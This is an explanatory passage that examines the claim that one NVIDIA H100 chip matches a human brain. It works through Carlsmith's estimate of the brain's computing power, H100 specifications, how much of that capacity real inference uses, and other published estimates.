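# The computational efficiency of AI reasoning compared with the human brain, including the claim that one H100 equals one brain

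## The units and machines being compared

A popular comparison holds that one H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA has sold since 2022, has about as much computing power as one human brain. The chip can perform roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought it more likely than not that this rate is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. The comparison can mislead readers about AI's efficiency, which can be measured as output per unit of computation, memory, energy, time, money or training data. A brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 on up to 700. If both perform 10^15 operations a second, they are equally fast, but the brain is up to 35 times as energy-efficient.

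### Amounts and rates

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. It measures an amount of computation, much as a kilometre measures a distance. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a rate, like kilometres per hour. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because NVIDIA writes "teraFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second, while Carlsmith writes "FLOPs" as the plural of FLOP.

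The computation needed to solve a puzzle or train a model is an amount, measured in FLOP, while the capacity of a chip or a brain is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. Comparing the two requires specifying how long the work takes. For example, a chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

Carlsmith measures computing power in FLOP/s but notes that it has other dimensions, such as memory capacity and the speed at which a machine can move data. Arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives late. The estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s therefore assumes adequate memory and communication, and Carlsmith warns against inferring directly from it which actual computers could do a brain's work. The estimate does not assume that neurons perform anything like floating-point operations.

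### The H100's specifications

NVIDIA sells several versions of the H100. "H100" usually means the SXM version, the faster of the two in the table. NVIDIA's specification page lists only the higher, "sparse" speeds, marked with an asterisk. The dense speeds are half of those, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page states.

| | H100 SXM | H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, dense | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 835 trillion FLOP/s |
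| 16-bit speed, sparse | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 1,671 trillion FLOP/s |
| 8-bit speed, dense | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 1,671 trillion FLOP/s |
| 8-bit speed, sparse | 3,958 trillion FLOP/s | 3,341 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 80 GB | 94 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.9 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 350–400 W |

The sparse speeds apply only if a model's makers have arranged its learned numbers so that two in every group of four are zero. The chip can then skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. Other models run at the dense speed. When NVIDIA (2022) announced the chip, it gave preliminary 16-bit speeds of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s dense and 2,000 trillion sparse. The "10^15" in the brain comparison is the dense 16-bit peak, rounded up by about one per cent.

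"16-bit" and "8-bit" describe how much memory each number takes up. Shorter numbers are less exact, but going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the speed. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, outside its special matrix units, the SXM chip reaches only 67 trillion FLOP/s, about a sixtieth of its sparse 8-bit speed. Sixteen bits is one reasonable middle choice. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be precise enough to represent the effect of a signal at a synapse, a connection between two neurons. At 8 bits, the chip's speed would be 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

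The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speed also matters when people count chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, converts chips of all kinds into "H100-equivalents" by their 8-bit speed, counting 1,979 trillion operations a second as one H100 (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, each H100-equivalent would count as about two brains, rather than the one given by the 16-bit speed.

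### How a language model uses operations

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Most of the computation is multiplication by the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives the general formula as 2MNK operations for M tokens passing through a layer with N × K parameters, or 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

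The usual rule counts only *active* parameters, because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The rule also leaves out the computation that relates each new token to the earlier text, which becomes significant when the text is very long.

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* applies the rule to GPT-4o, at the time OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so Epoch AI made a deliberately high guess of 400 billion parameters and assumed that a quarter are active, which gives 100 billion. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, one token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, and an answer of 500 tokens, or roughly 400 words, takes 10^14. An H100 at its dense 16-bit peak would do that in a tenth of a second, a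 rate of almost 5,000 tokens a second. That rate is a total across many users whose requests the chips process together, and a model of this size is too large to fit on one H100.

The figure of 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token is a guess, but probably a reasonable one for models of that generation. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 0.7 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. These figures are all within a factor of about three of the guess.

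The same arithmetic applies to a reasoning model, but it generates more tokens because it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Each token in that chain takes as much computation as a token of the answer. In an informal test, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o3-mini produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Longer tasks use many more tokens. On software tasks that take a person about an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, 200 to 2,000 times as many as the 500-token answer.

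### Rated speed and achieved speed

Real workloads fall short of an H100's peak performance, often by a lot. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve about 10% of peak when serving a model to users and 30 to 50% when training one. At 10%, the 500-token answer takes one second of chip time instead of a tenth of a second.

Epoch AI supports this guess with market prices. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP per million tokens. On H100s that rent for $2 an hour and run at their full 8-bit speed, a million tokens would cost 22 cents. Hosting companies charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit and paid only for chips, their H100s were running at about 6% of peak. Any profit or other cost would mean the true share was higher. Epoch AI allowed a range of 5 to 30% in its later calculation for GPT-5.

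Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, ran four models on an H100 NVL and measured how busy its processors were. Ordinary matrix multiplications kept the processors 92% busy on average while the chip read prompts, but only 9% busy while it generated tokens for one to eight requests at once. The chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but when generating, it has to finish each token before starting the next, so each request supplies only one row of numbers at a time.

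Even 9% overstates the share of useful arithmetic. The chip's matrix units work on blocks of 64 rows, so eight requests leave seven eighths of each block empty, and a single request leaves 63 of the 64 rows empty. Siavashi and colleagues calculate that the usual reading is 8 to 64 times too high, which would put the useful share at around 1% or less in these tests. This does not contradict Epoch AI's 10%, since companies with many users can group far more requests together.

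Some of the loss comes from the chip and some from the software. The 64-row block is built into the hardware, and according to Siavashi and colleagues, filling it requires processing more tokens at once; retuning the software will not help. Other losses look more avoidable. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), an H100 serving a small model to one user reached only 27% of its memory bandwidth. The server's CPU spent three quarters as much time launching and coordinating the work as the H100 spent doing it. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a specialised chip for generating tokens, reports a similar 32% for a model running across several H100s.

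The two kinds of loss can be hard to distinguish in published results. NVIDIA, citing benchmarks from April 2026, puts the cost of a million tokens from one open model at $0.09 on an H100 and $0.02 on its newer B200. But the two chips ran different software, which may explain part of the difference.

Carlsmith's 10^15 is an estimate of the computing speed that would be enough to match the brain with the right software, which may be very hard to create. The comparable quantity for an H100 is what it could do with software of that quality, which is at most its peak speed. The number of tokens a chip produces today measures only how much current models and programs get out of it.

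### Running a system and training it

The figures so far concern inference, the running of a finished model. Training takes far more computation because it runs the model many times while adjusting its parameters. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

Training a frontier language model takes far more computation. Epoch AI estimates that if everyone on Earth performed one calculation a second, the training would take about 400 million years. With 8 billion people, that is roughly 10^26 FLOP, which would take a single H100 running at 40% of its peak about 8,000 years. AI companies also use many times as much computation on experiments and unreleased models as on the final training run.

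A brain keeps learning while it works, so it has no clean division between training and use. Carlsmith's method allows for the changes in neurons and synapses that learning involves. It leaves out the computation needed to arrive at the right software in the first place, so the 10^15 FLOP/s figure covers running a brain-like system but not producing one.

### The brain in numbers

Carlsmith uses a round figure of 100 billion neurons. Many publications give the more precise-looking figure of 86 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, which supports an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other such study Goriely could find, of five female brains, gives 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference, but it hardly matters for comparisons that deal in factors of ten.

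The number of synapses matters more and is less certain. Researchers need an electron microscope to see synapses, which begin to decay shortly after death. Most estimates that Carlsmith found fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain.

Neurons signal by brief electrical pulses called spikes. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, but the average is far lower. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, below the 1 to 10 that many of the experts consulted for his report tended to use, because recordings may favour the most active cells and because spikes use energy. He cites Lennie, who estimated from the brain's energy use that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second. Lennie also calculated that an average of 1.8 a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

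The brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, or close to 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *Information Thermodynamics* gives a range of 10 to 20 watts. That is little power in absolute terms, but Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports that the brain uses 20% of the body's energy while making up about 2% of its weight.

The brain's power consumption depends very little on what the person is doing. According to *The restless brain*, the extra energy the brain uses during a task is often less than 5% of its resting consumption, so concentrating on a problem adds perhaps one watt to a 20-watt brain. An H100's consumption varies much more with the work. In *RPU*'s measurements, the chip drew 90% of its rated power while reading a prompt and 34% while generating tokens. An estimate of the energy a person spends on a puzzle can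 therefore change by a factor of 20, depending on whether it counts the whole 20 watts or only the extra one.

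## Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy wanted to forecast when AI systems would be able to do what people can do, and the brain is the only known system that does all of it. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and relied heavily on more than 30 experts in neuroscience, physics and computer science. Some of the main arguments came from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

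### Enough, but not the minimum

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, assuming the right software already exists. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a submission to the journal *Nature* within a week. Only the inputs and outputs count, so the computer does not have to work like a brain.

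A sufficient amount of computing power may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge when only one other bridge exists. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use fewer. Likewise, studying the brain can show that some number of FLOP/s is enough, but not how many fewer a more efficient program could use.

The estimate is also not an "equivalent" of the brain. No particular number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge until someone specifies what the bricks have to do, and "the FLOP/s of the brain" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean the FLOP/s needed to match the brain's performance by any method, by a method that resembles the brain's own, or by a method that engineers could realistically discover. These numbers could be very different.

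### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between neurons and estimates how much arithmetic would reproduce the effect of each. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

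The number of spikes arriving at synapses each second is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate.

| | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse. An arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can imitate this by adding one number to a running total. The high figure of 100 allows for complications. For instance, after a spike arrives, ions flow into the receiving cell at a rate that changes over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP to model that. The rest is a margin for anything else the simple model misses.

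Uncertainty about the FLOP per spike accounts for half of the spread, measured in orders of magnitude. Even perfect counts of synapses and spikes would leave a hundredfold range, because it is uncertain which details of a synapse matter to thinking. The midpoint of the full range on a logarithmic scale is 10^15 FLOP/s.

The table also depends on Carlsmith's choice, not shown in it, to count computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With one update per millisecond, at 1 FLOP each, the total would be 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the same model needs when it skips idle synapses. Carlsmith sees no reason to do arithmetic for idle synapses and regards the waste as an engineering problem that better hardware could avoid, though he acknowledges that his range depends heavily on this choice.

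A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor cost. But a synapse receives about one spike a second at most, while a model may need to check a thousand times a second whether a neuron should fire. Carlsmith considers three levels of detail for 10^11 neurons:

- A very simple function of the kind used in artificial neural networks, computed every 10 milliseconds, takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 for the brain.
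- A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 for the brain.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic description of how ions produce a spike, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 for the brain.

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models predict real neurons fairly well. One simple model predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex, and 82% of the spikes of another type of neuron. A different model predicted the activity of part of a rat's hippocampus with about 95% accuracy during a memory task. However, many of these tests used neurons in a dish, and some injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the branches that normally receive signals.

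Finally, the estimate has to include learning. In a well-known family of models, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, and Carlsmith estimates that each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. The standard method of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Slower changes should add little, because in adult mice only 3 to 5% of the tiny protrusions on which many synapses sit appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning and calls it one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

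Carlsmith estimates that spikes at synapses, firing decisions and learning each take at most 10^17 FLOP/s, so the upper total would be 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He ignores the factor of three because the inputs are so rough. He did not derive the three ranges independently, so their similarity is not evidence that they are correct. He began with 1 FLOP per spike and then checked whether allowing a hundred times as much would cover the other computation.

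### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computer's FLOP/s to the whole brain. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a popular choice because researchers know roughly what it does and can measure its inputs and outputs.

The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed in 1988 that the retina detects edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. With a million nerve fibres leaving the eye and ten detections a second for each, the retina would need 10^9 calculations a second. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating the path of a moving object and adjusting to an enormous range of light levels.

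More recent models predict the spikes that leave the retina. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on recordings from salamanders, and its predictions correlated with the real responses at above 0.7. The highest possible correlation was about 0.8, because the retina's responses vary from one viewing to the next. Carlsmith estimates that such a network needs 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the million cells of a human retina. This assumes that 2,500 cells share one network. In a typical experiment only 5 to 15 do, and each cell requires about 200 times as much computation. A network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells suggests 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

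Scaling from the retina to the brain adds another factor of a thousand in uncertainty. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons, uses about 4,000 times as much energy, and has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec's figure therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and the neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats the higher numbers as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 is too low. He suspects that the networks use far more arithmetic than is needed to do what the retina does, since nobody had tried hard to make them small.

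For the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, Carlsmith uses an image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2. It needs 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. Carlsmith's middle case then relies on two guesses. He assumes that recognising images occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, and that a network that truly matched human vision would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. That gives 10^12 FLOP/s for this part of the brain, or 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses give totals from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

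Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". The share of the cortex is especially doubtful, because the same neurons also respond to an animal's movements and expectations. He compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The result is still mildly reassuring, because an estimate well above 10^17 for the whole brain requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 does only about a thousandth of the computation needed to cover 1% of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

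### A ceiling from physics

The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on its computing power. It relies on Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy a computer must release as heat when it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0 without keeping a record. The cell now has one possible state instead of two, so its disorder has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings must absorb enough heat to raise their disorder by at least as much.

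The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The brain operates at about 310 kelvins, so erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. If a computer adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, the answer doesn't show which two numbers were added. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one loses at least 8 bits, so 20 watts could support no more than about 9 × 10^20 such operations a second. Current multiplication circuit designs also discard intermediate results, about 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19.

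These figures limit what a digital computer could do using as much energy as the brain, but they do not directly limit how many FLOP/s it would need to match the brain. The brain might do something useful while erasing few bits, and a computer might need many FLOP to reproduce it. In theory, a machine can do any computation while erasing very few bits, by keeping enough information to reverse each step.

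Carlsmith therefore needs evidence that the brain is not such a machine, and most of his evidence is about how much energy the brain's parts use. A single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the Landauer minimum for one bit. Each molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 36 times the minimum, and the brain can use at most 2 × 10^20 molecules a second. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. That would put the requirement below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

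Carlsmith finds these arguments persuasive but points out that they depend mainly on the judgement that biological parts are wasteful compared with the physical ideal, and very little on Landauer's principle. Most of the experts he asked shared that judgement. He concludes that a requirement above 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is very unlikely, but does not claim that physics rules it out.

### Inferring computation from communication

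Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and gives it little weight. The method infers how much computation would make sense given how much information the brain moves. Christiano roughly estimated that 10^11 bytes a second pass between neighbouring neurons and 10^9 travel across the brain. NVIDIA's V100, a chip two generations older than the H100, moves ten times as much over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. If the brain balances communication and computation about as well as the V100 does, it would perform no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

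The argument gives a very different answer if it includes memory. At one byte per synapse, storing as much as the brain does would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

*Brain performance in FLOPS*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimates the brain's computing power using a benchmark that measures how many links in a large network a computer can follow each second. If each spike at a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows roughly 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links a second. Eight top supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP for each link they could follow. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar ratio, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

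### Carlsmith's conclusion and other estimates

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and "more likely than not" could mean only slightly better than even odds. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

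Published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts, which has not substantially updated its review since 2015. Some of the best-known are:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | 10^14 | The retina, scaled up |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 10^14 to 10^15 | Models of hearing and of the cerebellum, scaled up |
| Drexler (2019) | Below 10^15 | AI systems for tasks such as speech recognition and translation, scaled up |
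| Carlsmith (2020) | 10^13 to 10^17 | Signals between neurons |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 | Emulation at three levels of detail |

Sandberg and Bostrom's numbers are much higher mainly because they estimated what it would take to emulate a human brain, which means copying its inner workings closely enough for the copy to behave like the original. The 10^18 figure covers a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 includes the detailed electrical behaviour of the cells, and 10^25 adds the chemistry of their metabolism. Participants at a 2007 workshop considered this range the most plausible, although people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample. Even the 10^18 figure assumes that the simulation updates at regular intervals instead of only when a spike arrives, which may account for much of the gap between it and Carlsmith's 10^15.

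Drexler based his estimates on existing AI systems. Baidu's speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, approached human accuracy using about 10^9 FLOP/s. Drexler assumed that the same task uses at least 0.1% of the brain's activity, which implies at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A similar estimate based on Google's translation system gave 10^13 FLOP/s. The weak point is again the assumed share of the brain, and a person who understands a sentence does much more than transcribe it.

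Agreement among the published estimates is limited evidence that they are correct, because many authors used the same method. They multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate, and their results differ mostly because they chose different values for the two. Carlsmith notes that if this method is wrong, none of those estimates is a good guide.

All the estimates are also uncertain because scientists understand little about how brains process information. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations, and lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and manipulate everything. The methods revealed patterns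 in the data but not how the chip processes information.

### Could the true figure be much higher?

The most serious challenge concerns dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives signals. In the simplest models, dendrites only pass signals to the cell body, which adds them up. Real dendrites can combine signals in more complicated ways and produce spikes of their own. One set of recordings from living animals showed five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body.

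Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tried to find out how complicated a single neuron is. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond, which took a network with seven layers. For each millisecond of the neuron's activity, that network does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons needs such a network, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

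Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond to a chemical signal at the synapse. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors' effects from the simulated cell, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith gives several reasons not to rely on the 10^21 figure. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might be enough. They aimed to predict every spike and voltage change very precisely, while the brain may in many cases use only the average rate of firing. They also imitated another simulation, not a living cell. More fundamentally, a neuron that is hard to predict is not necessarily doing much useful computation, just as a hurricane that takes a supercomputer to predict can't be used as one.

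Beniaguev and colleagues proposed going beyond prediction by training a real neuron to do something that their seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for a much higher estimate, but Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Without such a test, the objections show only that 10^21 may be unnecessary, not that 10^15 is enough.

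Amodei offered a more general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. They branch like a tree, which limits how many separate calculations they can perform. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up and applying one further function takes about 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Even with a separate branch for every input, it would rise only about elevenfold.

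However, this comparison assumes that the model processes all 1,000 inputs at every step, whereas Carlsmith counts only the inputs that receive a spike. If each input receives one spike per second, that averages one input per millisecond. If the model still had to update 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, it could need 100 or 1,000 times as much computation. The tree argument therefore supports Carlsmith's estimate only if there are few branches to model, as several of his experts expected, or if the model can update them less often.

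Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, could also add to the total. In zebrafish, some glia help the animal decide when to give up on an action that is not working, although neuroscientists long thought that glia only supported neurons. The human brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if each took as much computation to model as a neuron, including them would at most double the estimate. Glia seem unlikely to do most of the brain's computing, because each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith makes similar arguments about hormone-like signals, electric fields and blood flow, which are mostly slower than spikes or affect whole groups of cells at once. He is less sure about direct electrical connections between neurons. They appear to be much rarer than ordinary synapses, but a model might have to update them a thousand times as often.

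The computing power needed for timing and learning is less certain. Neurons in an owl's hearing system can detect timing differences of less than ten millionths of a second, and a model that needed such precision everywhere would need far more computing power. But such precision may be rare, or may come from combining many less precise signals. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are many more channels than synapses.

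Carlsmith argues that the many possible reasons the estimate could be too low are not independent, so the chance that at least one is correct is smaller than it would be if they were. If neuroscientists are right to favour simple models of synapses, they are probably right about dendrites too, and likewise if they are wrong.

### Could it be much lower?

The mechanistic method would badly overestimate the power of an ordinary chip. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs 10^14 FLOP/s, because a single FLOP takes thousands of transistors. If neurons and synapses are more like transistors than like complete arithmetic units, 10^15 FLOP/s could be far too high an estimate for the brain.

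This shows that the method can fail, but not that it fails for the brain. Nobody knows whether a synapse corresponds to a transistor, an arithmetic unit or something else. A model built at the wrong level could also leave out processes the brain needs, which would make the estimate too low.

Recordings from the brain offer more direct evidence for a lower number. Neurons are noisy, and large groups of them often seem to represent the same thing. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity. If a computer could track those variables instead of every cell, it might need much less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wrote that with more time, he would have investigated this next. But experimenters usually give animals very simple tasks, and describing the activity during harder tasks might take more variables.

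Another argument for a lower estimate is that people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think well. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet a few people are born without one and, by some accounts, have nearly normal intelligence. Carlsmith does not lower his estimate for this reason. People without a cerebellum often have trouble controlling their movements, and he wants a figure that covers everything a brain can do, including surgery and calligraphy. The cerebellum also accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use, so leaving it out would probably change the result by much less than a factor of ten.

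The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers can avoid. It is made of slow, unreliable cells that grow from a compact set of genetic instructions, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch. Some of the brain's activity may serve only to cope with these limits, and a computer could skip it. Carlsmith finds the case for a figure below his range stronger than the case for one above it. He adds that the comparison is somewhat lopsided, because it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary.

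## The claim that one H100 has the computing power of a brain

People who equate an H100 with a brain may mean any of three things:

- The chip's peak speed roughly equals the FLOP/s that are probably enough to match a brain.
- One chip could run a mind as capable as a person's, at human speed, given software that nobody has yet written.
- One chip already does so with today's models.

Carlsmith's estimate directly concerns only whether the chip and the brain match in speed, and its range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s means an H100 could equal anything from a hundred brains to a hundredth of one. Concluding from equal speed that the chip could support a mind also requires assuming that it has enough memory and bandwidth, and that the missing program could keep it close to its peak speed. The estimate is not evidence about today's models, because Carlsmith assumed the right software and did not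 examine existing programs. Testing the claim for today's models requires measuring how much work a model gets done on a chip.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing power of whole civilisations, uses "brain-equivalents" only as a reference unit and does not claim that so many FLOP/s would reproduce a mind. It sets the unit at 10^16 FLOP/s, the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17, which makes an H100 a tenth of a brain-equivalent.

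### The comparison in print

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast when computers would become "equivalent" to brains long before the H100 existed. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith compared his estimate for the brain with the machines of 2020. A V100 cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of his central estimate. The Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 400 times that estimate. The H100, released in 2022, is about ten times as fast as the V100, so its published speed roughly equals Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain.

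Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that the brain's computing power is around 10^15 FLOP/s, "on par with" an H100.

Others start from the same estimate and end up with many more chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, converts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s into 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, then raises this to 10^24 on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. About 30 H100s running at peak all year would perform that much computation, though the model allows for the estimate to be off by a factor of 100 either way. The increase makes sense for software that engineers are likely to write, which may be less efficient than the brain's own methods. Carlsmith's figure assumes software without this inefficiency.

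*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses 10^18 FLOP per subjective second in a worked example, which would take a thousand H100s. Its table lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is the sparse figure. Combining that figure with Carlsmith's estimate would make one H100 equal to two brains.

### Byrnes's argument for a gaming card

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a machine less powerful than an H100 could probably run AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds. Byrnes required it to invent new science as skillfully as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming graphics card at the time, could run such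 an AI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

Both figures are for software that nobody has, because they refer to a time about three years after the method of building such an AI becomes widely known.

Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's estimate that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second, and lowers the top of the range to 10^14. He considers 10^14 a much better guess than 10^15 for the number of synapses. He thinks the higher number comes partly from an unexplained figure in a talk and partly from a calculation that gives every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex have. He also prefers a firing rate of 0.1 spikes per second to 1, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and have few of the brain's synapses. Multiplying 10^14 synapses by 0.1 spikes per second gives 10^13,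 so his upper figure of 10^14 is ten times what his preferred numbers imply.

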